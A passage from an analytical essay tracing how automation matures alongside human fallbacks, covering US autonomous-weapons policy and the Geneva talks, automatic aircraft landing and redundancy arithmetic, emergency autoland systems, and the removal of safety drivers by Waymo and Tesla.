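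The Department of Defense's 2012 version of this exemption covered only "manned installations" and the "onboard defense of manned platforms". The 2023 text adds networked defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the ship it protects. It also adds a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". These weapons, too, may select only materiel targets, but the new exemption omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or saturating.

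The danger to a crew would justify the opposite. With nobody aboard, a mistaken shot can still kill someone nearby, while failing to stop an attack loses only the machine. The wording could be defended on practical grounds, since link delay might make an uncrewed boat easy to sink if it had to ask a remote supervisor for permission before each shot. But that argument would also support limiting the exemption to attacks that leave no time to ask.

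Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that the addition makes it easier to develop armed robots, such as a robot dog with a gun, so long as the weapon defends the robot against equipment and not people. How much easier depends on how strictly officials read the word "defending". The exemption applies to the way a weapon is "intended to be used", but a gun meant to protect a robot from other machines could physically be used in other ways. The weapon still goes through testing and the ordinary approval process, and the department says officials should document why an exemption applies. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't easily tell how well these checks work.

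Human Rights Watch (2023) also pointed out that the new definition of an autonomous weapon refers to an "operator" where the old one had a "human operator". A computer program still can't fill the role, because the glossary of the 2023 text defines an operator as a person. The group's larger demands were that the reviews be transparent, that waivers be rare, and that the United States pass a law and work for a treaty.

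The 2023 text may not last much longer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, and no revised text seems to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In the letter, quoted by DefenseScoop, he warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths, and adversaries who might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

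### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them.

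At the week of talks that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

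Whoever writes the text will have the same trouble defining these weapons as the American drafters did. A rule against any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval would ban Phalanx, which few navies would give up, while one covering only weapons beyond anyone's control might allow a drone whose supervisor rarely looks at it. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely, so the delegates will be defining these weapons as armies start to use them.

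### Dating the three steps

The automated task on the ship is stopping an incoming missile, from detection to firing, while in the uncrewed weapon it is finding the way to a target after launch.

| Step | Defending a crewed ship | Uncrewed weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic function | By about 1980, with Phalanx | 1866 for holding a set course, 1943 for homing |
| 2. Routine automatic use, with a person able to take over | From about 1980, though the person can only stop the gun | Skipped |
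| 3. Fallback withdrawn | Not yet | On entering service: by 1943 for homing torpedoes, 1944 for the V-1 |

If homing counts, uncrewed weapons came first by nearly four decades. If a weapon must also select its target, most uses of the 1943 torpedo don't qualify, and Phalanx should instead be compared with a loitering munition such as Harpy. Like the torpedo, Harpy entered service with nobody able to take over, so the stricter test doesn't change the order of steps for the uncrewed weapon.

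This history is poor evidence that autonomy matures beside a person who later becomes unnecessary. The torpedo didn't develop from the gun, and although ships gradually automated their gunnery, the crews stayed aboard. The history is equally poor evidence for the linear account, because neither the torpedo nor the V-1 went through a period of routine remote control. Mindell's expectation that step 3 will be rare outside controlled surroundings also fits poorly with weapons at sea, at least those meant to destroy themselves on arrival.

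Step 3 could still reach ship defence through the uncrewed vessels that the 2023 directive added. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat can fall back on a human only while the communications link works, and an enemy about to attack the boat has a strong reason to jam that link.

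## How far has automatic flight gone with pilots on board?

The autopilot that kept the Kettering Bug level in 1918 had started out in an aircraft with people aboard. The company of American inventor Elmer Sperry developed a gyroscopic stabiliser in 1912, and his son Lawrence demonstrated it at an air-safety competition in Paris in 1914. Aharon David, an aerospace engineer, told the magazine Vertical that Lawrence raised his hands in the cockpit while his assistant stood on the wing. Both men stood on the wings in another fly-by, according to the National Research Council.

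Within four years the same invention was flying with nobody aboard. The US Navy paid for the Hewitt-Sperry Automatic Airplane, a flying bomb. In the first tests in 1917, a pilot took off and then let the machinery fly. In March 1918 a version without a pilot flew about 1,000 yards. The US Army's Kettering Bug added a counter that cut the engine after a set number of revolutions, so that the bomb would come down at roughly the right distance. Neither weapon was used in combat.

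The stabiliser works by feedback. A spinning gyroscope keeps its direction while the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between the two measures the tilt. The machine compares that angle with the wanted one, moves a control surface to reduce the difference, and measures again. In the simplest version:

surface angle = K × (wanted tilt − actual tilt)

If K is 0.5, a wing that is 4 degrees low produces 2 degrees of correction. The correction falls to 1 degree when the wing is 2 degrees low, and to zero when the wings are level. But the aircraft is still rolling at that moment, so it overshoots unless the designer adds a term that opposes the speed of the roll. A steady push, such as a heavy wing, causes a different error. If the wing takes 1 degree of correction to hold up, the formula supplies it only while the wing is 2 degrees low, so the aircraft flies tilted. Designers fix this with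 a term that grows for as long as the error lasts.

None of this involves choosing where to go. A stabiliser will hold an aircraft level even when it is heading into a hillside, so it is a convenience for a pilot but is adequate on its own only for a bomb.

### Landing in fog

Ships, trains and cars can slow down in fog, but an aeroplane has to keep up its speed and must eventually come down, as Stewart observed in *Fog Landings for Airliners* in 1963. London's fog, thick with coal smoke, could practically close Heathrow for days, so British European Airways had more reason than most airlines to want automatic landing. The British government began setting up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945. Taylor explained in *Automatic Blind Landing* (1945) that the unit would work on automatic landing before improving the approach any further, because radio beams due to come into general use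 would already make bad-weather landings much easier. The American authorities preferred to keep the pilot flying, with better instruments, but changed their minds after sending an airliner to England in 1961 to try the British system.

An aircraft finds the runway with two radio beams, one for its left-right position and one for its height. Each beam consists of two overlapping signals, and the receiver compares their strengths. If the left-hand signal is stronger, the aircraft is too far left, and the autopilot turns it right using the same kind of feedback loop that keeps the wings level.

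Errors have to be small by the end of the approach. On the usual three-degree descent, an aircraft is about 6,000 feet from touchdown at a height of 300 feet and about 2,000 feet away at 100 feet. A sideways correction that takes ten seconds at 180 knots covers about 3,000 feet, so there is room for it at 300 feet but not at 100.

Below about 200 feet the height beam was too inaccurate to follow, so the British engineers had the autopilot ignore it and keep descending as it had in the previous few seconds. At about 50 feet, a radio altimeter that could distinguish heights two feet apart triggered the flare, in which the nose comes up and the throttles close for a gentle touchdown. If a crosswind had made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, the autopilot then swung the nose into line with the runway.

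Which automatic landing came first depends on how much of the landing the machine had to do. In January 1945 a Boeing 247 airliner landed itself in complete darkness at Defford, in England. It didn't need to flare because it was slow enough to fly straight onto the ground. The first automatic landing with paying passengers is usually dated to 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident arrived at Heathrow from Paris. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, puts the number of passengers at 80 and calls the landing an "Autoflare", meaning that the machine controlled only the vertical motion while a pilot steered. A contributor to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, adds that the weather was fair. The FAST Museum, which keeps a Trident cockpit, dates the first "genuinely 'blind'" landing on a scheduled flight to 4 November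 1966. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

### The arithmetic of spare channels

The British standard for automatic landing was no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. One channel of an autopilot is a complete set of sensors, computer and motors. If a channel fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and a failure is fatal only in the last 36 seconds (a hundredth of an hour), the chance of a fatal failure is 1 in 100,000 per landing, a hundred times what the standard allowed.

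With a second channel, a comparator can detect that the two disagree but not which is wrong, so it has to disconnect both. Either channel can fail, so this happens twice as often as a failure in a single channel. Disconnecting is better than letting a faulty channel push the nose down, provided a pilot can see the runway and take over. The Trident had a two-channel system in June 1965. In thick fog the pilot can't see the runway, so the automatic landing has to continue after a failure. Brown and Gurney note in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* that aviation authorities had generally required this when visibility along the runway was below 400 metres.

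With three channels, the two that agree can outvote the third and disconnect it. The automatic landing fails only if two channels fail within the same 36 seconds. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is about 3p², where p is the chance that any one channel fails in that time.

| Arrangement | What ends the automatic landing | Chance per landing |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Its failure | 1 in 100,000 |
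| Two channels and a comparator | Either one failing | 1 in 50,000 |
| Three channels with a vote | Two failing | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| Three channels, with 2% of faults shared by all | Almost always a shared fault | 1 in 5 million |

Multiplying p by p assumes that channels fail independently. In the last row, 2% of faults strike all three channels at once, so the chance of losing all three is 2% of p. That is over 600 times the independent figure and twice the permitted risk. A fourth channel wouldn't help. The designer has to get the shared portion below 1%, for instance by using separate power supplies and keeping the same mistake out of all three computers.

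Some shared faults come from outside the aircraft. All three channels follow the same beam, which an aircraft taxiing off the runway can distort by reflection, so airports keep arrivals further apart in fog. The figure for three channels also applies only if all three are working when the approach begins. If one has already failed unnoticed, the figure for two channels applies.

Engineers cannot confirm an accident rate of one in ten million landings by counting, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million landings without an accident. Even 50,000 flawless Trident landings would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and the scatter of touchdown points in tests, so its accuracy depends on how completely they have identified what can go wrong.

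Modern rules have a similar basis. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on aircraft systems, starts from a rate of one serious accident caused by system failures per ten million flight hours. It "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so it allows each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) also requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as landing by hand.

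In 1989 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand in dense fog, using a display that projects guidance in front of the pilot's eyes. The display was a much cheaper alternative to automatic landing, and its use fits Mindell's expectation that people return to an active role in automated systems.

### When the machine is the fallback

Airliner pilots back up the autopilot, but some newer systems leave the flying to the pilot and take over only if the pilot fails.

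Fighter pilots often die by flying a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of their height or fainted in a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's satellite position and predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it steers the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

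The system acts at the last instant because fighters fly low on purpose, and pilots would switch it off if it kept interfering. A person would find that timing hard to match. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses roughly 140 metres of altitude while pulling out at five times the force of gravity, and it drops another 100 metres for every second the pilot hesitates.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also says that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how it saved an allied pilot who lost consciousness during training. Amanda Simpson, a pilot and former Airbus research head, says in Aerospace America that pilots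 at first resented losing control to the system but that most now accept it.

A passenger can start Garmin's Autoland by pressing a red button, or the system can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces itself by radio, lands, stops the aircraft and shuts down the engine. Regulators first approved it in 2020, and over 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

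Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It sent air traffic control a message that the pilots were incapacitated, which was untrue. The operator said the pilots chose to leave it on because of icing, cloud and mountains, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. US aviation officials said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

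The Autoland landing at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport succeeded, but two conscious pilots were on board and could have taken over. A flight with only passengers left to press the button would be a harder test. Even then, Autoland could be far less reliable than an airliner's system and still be useful. If it failed in one of every 100 emergencies, it would save 99 flights that would otherwise probably have crashed, but an airline using it every day would lose one flight in 100. An emergency system can therefore enter service long before it is reliable enough for ordinary flights, and Garmin's may be used only in an emergency.

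### Why airliners still have pilots

Early airliners needed five people on the flight deck. Automation and better equipment made the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer unnecessary, leaving two pilots. The number has stayed at two for decades, even though Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its pilots held their hands over the controls.

The remaining obstacle is mostly unanticipated failures. Regulators can check calculations about known faults, but they have no agreed way to show that a machine will cope with unknown ones. David thinks machine learning has already surpassed people at the narrow task of flying, but he agrees that nobody can yet prove it safe. The handover from machine to crew can go wrong, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009, and pilots who seldom fly by hand lose practice, but neither problem is evidence that the machine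 could have managed alone.

Pilots' groups have tried to quantify what crews contribute. Pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and 99.9994% of these malfunctions don't lead to an accident, according to Cleared to Dream's *White Paper Reduced Crew Operations*, which presents the American pilots' union's case. The Air Current reports that Jon Holbrook, a NASA scientist, calculated that pilots step in to keep flights safe over 157,000 times for every serious accident to which pilot error contributes. These are probably the same estimate in two forms, since one in 157,000 is about 0.0006%.

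The estimate shows that crews are busy, but it doesn't show that each intervention prevented a crash. Some malfunctions would have been harmless, and software could have handled others. Simpson describes losing an engine at take-off in an A350 simulator and finding that the aircraft had already done nearly every item on the emergency checklist. The estimate doesn't include the number that matters, which is how many of those 157,000 cases the automation couldn't have handled.

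Airlines also have a legal reason to keep a captain, who has final authority over the flight and is responsible for it. The King Air's operator cited its pilots' emergency authority to justify leaving Autoland on, so the decision was legally theirs even while Autoland flew the aircraft. The pilots' union opposes smaller crews, with jobs as well as safety at stake. Simpson doubts that the public would yet board an aircraft without a pilot.

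### One pilot awake and one asleep

Manufacturers have asked for "extended minimum crew operations", in which two pilots would take off and land together, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this. The idea appeals to airlines because, Simpson says, long flights could use two pilots instead of four. Single-pilot flying from take-off to landing might come later.

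EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study flying airliners with only one pilot at the controls. The study, published in June 2025, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

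When one pilot sleeps, no other pilot is awake to notice if the one flying falls ill. In one simulation study, colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to detect this, picking up signs such as sweating or odd remarks. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The simulator procedure barred the woken pilot from making decisions for 15 minutes, which most crews found hard to obey in an emergency.

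Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions either. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only when the colleague came back and they went through the options together. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for 150 minutes without using the toilet, while healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between toilet visits.

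The study is limited because the manufacturers didn't supply details of the systems they plan to add, and one experiment had few participants and found no effect of grogginess on performance. Rutten and colleagues therefore showed that equal safety is unproven, a weaker finding than showing that one pilot is more dangerous. Their economic finding may hurt the proposal more, because they expect no savings unless regulators also relax limits on pilots' working hours.

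The European regulator said that single-pilot flying was not foreseeable within the next decade. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the findings a "reality check" but warned that the motives behind the single-pilot proposal remained, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Airbus replied that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations". Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may now stay at the research stage for some years.

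EASA now wants new cockpit technology proven in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This is roughly what we would expect if autonomy matures beside a person. However, two-pilot flights can show how often an alertness monitor's readings match the other pilot's judgment, but much less about how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

### Cargo with nobody aboard

Uncrewed cargo flights put no passengers at risk, but they can still endanger people on the ground. They have so far progressed from small aircraft towards larger ones. The American company Zipline has delivered blood and medicines since 2016, starting in Rwanda, using drones too small to hold a pilot. In November 2023 another American company, Reliable Robotics, flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, with nobody aboard and a pilot supervising from a control centre about 50 miles away.

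Large freighters still had pilots in 2026. Simpson predicts big autonomous cargo aircraft by 2050, but outside the Western world, in places that badly need freight and whose governments will allow them. She expects decades of driverless taxis and smaller pilotless aircraft to make the public more willing to accept them. If she is right, people will accept pilotless freighters because of their experience with other autonomous vehicles, rather than because airlines gradually reduced their crews.

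### Dating the three steps

| Step | Holding an aircraft level | Landing an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic function | By 1914 | By January 1945 |
| 2. Routine automatic use, with a person able to take over | By the 1930s, with airline autopilots | 1965 for the flare, within about three years for the whole landing |
| 3. Fallback withdrawn | Not in airliners; 1944 in the V-1 | Not yet |

Ground-collision avoidance and Garmin's Autoland don't fit the table well, because they take over from a pilot who was flying. They can fly an aircraft with no capable person aboard, but only for the rare minutes when the pilot has failed.

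The first two steps came early with pilots on board, and uncrewed aircraft used an invention from crewed aircraft to fly level. Airliners have still not taken the third step, about sixty years after the first automatic landings with passengers. They come closest when landing in thick fog. Pilots who can't see the runway can still climb away and try again, but in the last few seconds they can't safely finish the landing by eye. If one autopilot channel fails then, only the other two can finish it.

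## Did driverless cars grow out of driver assistance?

Airliners still carry pilots after about sixty years of capable automation. Cars are a better test of where pairing a person with automation leads, because engineers have automated driving from two starting points. Carmakers added functions to cars that people were already driving, while an American defence agency, and later Google, set out to build driverless cars. Google's project was carrying the public without a driver by 2020, more than five years before Tesla did so by building on driver assistance. But Google's project had first paid people to sit behind the wheel for over a decade.

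### From cruise control to looking away

Chrysler began selling cruise control in 1958. It held a set speed by the same kind of feedback that keeps an aircraft's wings level, but it could not detect obstacles. Adaptive cruise control, which went on sale in the 1990s, uses radar or laser to measure the gap to the car ahead and slows down to preserve it. Lane keeping uses a camera to find the painted lines, estimates the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the direction it is pointing, and steers to correct both. A car that does both while the driver watches is at Level 2. Mercedes had one on sale in 2013, and Tesla's Autopilot followed in 2015.

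Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) went to a few customers in 2020 and to any North American buyer in 2022. It also handles junctions, traffic lights and turns, and can complete many ordinary trips without the driver touching the controls. It is still Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. Tesla now calls it "FSD (Supervised)", and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes in a footnote that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

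A few carmakers have gone one level further and let the driver look away. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022. The Mercedes system worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds to take over when it reached its limits. In that time a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and the system has to handle whatever happens on the way. A Level 3 system therefore needs to be nearly good enough to drive alone before it can safely let the driver look away. This is perhaps why carmakers started with traffic jams, where a car can stop if the driver doesn't respond.

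### Races with nobody aboard

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the American military's ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with a race in March 2004, offering $1 million to the vehicle that could drive itself fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard and no remote control. The vehicle that got farthest, built at Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles.

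Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air force base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and merge with other vehicles, some driven by people. Six cars finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won.

These cars were uncrewed only during the races. Stanford's team had spent months riding in Stanley and used their own driving to teach it what ground was safe. They counted any ground the car crossed with a person steering as passable, so they didn't have to label thousands of patches of desert by hand. During the races, a crewed DARPA vehicle followed each robot. Its crew could stop the robot by radio, but nobody could steer it.

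### The product Google dropped

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired from both winning teams. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, ran the project at first, and Chris Urmson, the technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team, later took over. The cars drove on public roads with two employees in front, one ready to take the wheel and the other watching the software on a laptop. By October 2010 they had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional help.

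The system soon worked well enough on freeways to look like a product. In about 2012 Google lent equipped cars to employees for their commutes. The volunteers promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. One of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. He said it was hard for them to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around the car.

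Google gave up the product and aimed for a car that would never need its passenger's help, rather than trying to monitor the driver more strictly, as several carmakers have since done. It never published the results as a formal study, so outsiders don't know how many of the volunteers behaved this way or how quickly it began. But Google had a clear commercial reason to sell the system, and it stopped because of what it saw on the recordings.

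Google still relied on employees as a fallback, though it had decided not to rely on customers. Its test drivers were also supervising a car that was usually right, and were presumably bored too. But they were trained and worked limited shifts, often with a colleague beside them, and Google could dismiss anyone who fell asleep.

### When can the safety driver leave?

A company that wants to remove its safety drivers has to know how the car would behave without them. Miles driven with them aboard don't show this directly, because the absence of collisions could be due to either the car or the driver.

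Companies start by counting disengagements, when control passes from the machine to the person. California made companies that test there report them every year. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles over the 14 months to November 2015, with 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the system detected a fault in itself and signalled the driver to take over. In the other 69, the driver took over for safety.

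The count alone is a poor measure of progress. A company can reduce it by driving on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes testing more dangerous. Many takeovers are also unnecessary. Google's engineers therefore replayed those 69 events in a simulator, without the driver's action, to see what the car would have done. In 13 cases it would have hit something, and in two of those the object was a traffic cone. The drivers had therefore prevented about one contact every 33,000 miles. In the other 56 cases the simulated car hit nothing, but the engineers found behaviour that might have caused a collision in slightly different circumstances.

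The same reasoning gives a simple sum:

contacts without a driver = contacts that happened + contacts the driver prevented

Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo, formerly Google's project, published figures of this kind in October 2020. They covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts, many of them trivial, and simulations indicated that the drivers had prevented another 29. Counting only the actual contacts would therefore miss more than half of those the cars might have had without safety drivers. Drivers prevented a contact about once every 210,000 miles, less than a sixth as often as in 2015, although Phoenix's wide suburban streets probably account for some of the improvement.

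Simulation has a weakness, because engineers have to guess how other people would have reacted. If a cyclist swerved when the safety driver braked, for example, they have to guess what the cyclist would have done if the car hadn't braked. But simulators can repeat one difficult moment thousands of times, with the cyclist a little faster or the light a little worse. Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles by 2019.

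Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on real roads by early 2020. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles of driving, so by the rule that applied to automatic landings, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate. Waymo passed that distance in spring 2026, after more than five years of driving the public around without a safety driver. When it decided to remove safety drivers, it had driven too little to judge by deaths, so it relied on milder events, which are common enough to count, and assumed that a car that avoids minor collisions will also avoid fatal ones.

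Developers removed the human driver gradually. In 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's prototypes. Waymo ran cars near Phoenix with an empty driver's seat from 2017, at first with an employee in the back. When it opened a paid service there in December 2018, it put safety drivers in the cars again. It offered rides without them to the general public in October 2020. Uber and Cruise also used safety drivers, and serious accidents helped to end both programmes.

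### Tesla as the direct test

Waymo's history doesn't settle whether driver assistance can grow into a driverless car, because Waymo never sold driver assistance. Tesla has tried this approach, and its drivers had covered over six billion miles with FSD by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The best argument for the approach is that so much driving includes more rare events. Something that happens once in ten million miles would have happened about 600 times in those six billion miles, compared with twice in Waymo's first 20 million.

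Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee in the front seat and a version of the software that its customers supervise. According to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had forecast that the network would reach half the American population by the end of that year. By then, Tesla had hardly begun to remove the employees.

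Tesla removed the monitors from its robotaxis in stages during 2026. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) describes how the company first moved them from the front seat to a car following behind, much as DARPA had done in the desert, and later kept only occasional remote control. Rides without a monitor began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in three Florida cities in July. By late July, paying passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car. Musk had announced the removal in Austin in January, but Tesla seems to have completed it there only in August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

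Progress then became much faster. Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles on 3 September, the day its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin. By the end of the month the total was nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this included supervised driving. If all ten million were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week since September, more than three times September's pace. This is possible for a fleet of about 1,300 cars, at roughly 100 miles a day each.

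So a driverless service has grown out of driver assistance. But the last step was more noticeable than Raj Rajkumar predicted when he said people would barely notice it. Even after its customers had supervised billions of miles, Tesla needed hired monitors, following cars and more than a year of local service, roughly what Waymo had needed. The cars also became driverless in only some of the places where customers already used FSD. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that most of the service areas are small parts of their cities and that the cars keep to slower routes and largely avoid highways. Tesla had been the clearest example of the strategy that the International Transport Forum called "something everywhere", but it switched to "everything somewhere" to take the person out.

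It is hard to say why those supervised miles didn't help more. Customers take over for many reasons, including impatience, so their interventions are less informative than those of a trained tester who writes a report. Tesla's reliance on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses, may also have made the problem harder. Tesla may have started later on the work that only a driverless car requires, such as handling breakdowns.

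Outsiders can't check how Tesla decided that the monitors could leave. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, points out that Tesla has released neither detailed disengagement data nor a breakdown of the miles by city. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have safety drivers, which Lambert attributes to the company's reluctance to give the state the data it would require for anything above Level 2. A million miles is also too short a distance to learn much about fatal accidents, since human drivers would be expected to cause about one death every 80 million miles.

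### Rides, miles and private cars

Waymo is still far larger. It provides more than half a million rides a week and had driven over 270 million miles without a safety driver by the end of June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). By September, it was open in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month.

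Waymo's cars drive many of their miles with nobody aboard. In the third quarter of 2026 they drove 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). On those miles the cars were heading to a pick-up or waiting for one. The empty miles were about eight times the unsupervised distance that Tesla had reported for its whole history by the end of that quarter.

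Ordinary owners have not reached this point. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter, as 苏 reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026), and all of those drivers are still supposed to watch the road. Musk has promised buyers since 2016 that their cars would drive unsupervised. The promised date is now the second quarter of 2027, and the promise covers less than it did. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that owners would be able to add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where Tesla already runs the service.

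Tesla also plans to sell some Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Buyers couldn't take over if the software failed, because the car has no steering wheel. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, wonders what buyers would do with one before the software for private use exists.

A customer's Model Y differs from a Robotaxi largely in how it is operated. A company that runs its own fleet can choose the streets, inspect the cars every day, stop them all in bad weather and employ people to rescue one that gets stuck. A private owner wants to go wherever they like and may not have cleaned the cameras. If these differences are what hold private cars back, better driving software will help only partly, and the first unsupervised cars that people own will probably be managed by somebody else.

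### Was Mindell wrong?

Mindell's 2015 forecast of where fully autonomous vehicles would operate was wrong. He expected them only in well-controlled niches, but Waymo operates in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, which are not controlled environments even though Waymo stays inside areas it has mapped. California did bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered a construction closure, which is close to the trouble Mindell foresaw for a system that depends on up-to-date maps. But Waymo still provides half a million rides a week on surface streets, where there are also roadworks.

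Another reason for his doubts, he told MIT News, was that people were "not comfortable" giving up control of their driving to a big, opaque corporation. Some people still feel that way, but Waymo has found enough willing riders.

His other forecast, that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful, has held up better. By October 2025, Tesla's customers had driven over 20 times as many miles with FSD, which they have to supervise, as Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Supervised driving is not obviously losing ground either. FSD subscriptions rose by 67% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California in September were up by 50%. These figures don't show that passengers prefer one to the other, because driverless cars compete with taxis, while assistance is something people add to a car they were going to buy anyway. Tesla, the most successful seller of assistance,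 is also investing in cars without steering wheels.

A commenter offered to bet Mindell that mass production of Level 4 cars, defined as 10,000 a year, would begin before 2030. The commenter would be in a good position, because Tesla's Texas factory can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs, although Tesla warns that capacity is not the same as output.

The remaining defence is that driverless cars still depend on people behind the scenes. Mindell told MIT News that the most advanced vehicles in other fields still had a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network", and Waymo's cars stop for help from remote staff about once every 200 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, agrees. He told Sataua that Waymo's service is "not autonomous driving" but a highly automated operation that still relies on many people out of sight.

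This is a fair description of the business, and it supports Mindell's claim that automation moves human work around more than it removes it, but it doesn't make his forecast right. In 2015 he said that people would still be wanted "there", to reduce the risk to life. A remote adviser who helps a stopped car is not there in that sense, because the car has to brake by itself if a child runs into the road. If Mindell had predicted driverless taxis in a dozen cities, supported by remote advisers, people would have taken it as a forecast that Google's approach, which he called brittle, would succeed.

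### Dating the three steps

The function is driving a car through a whole trip on public roads.

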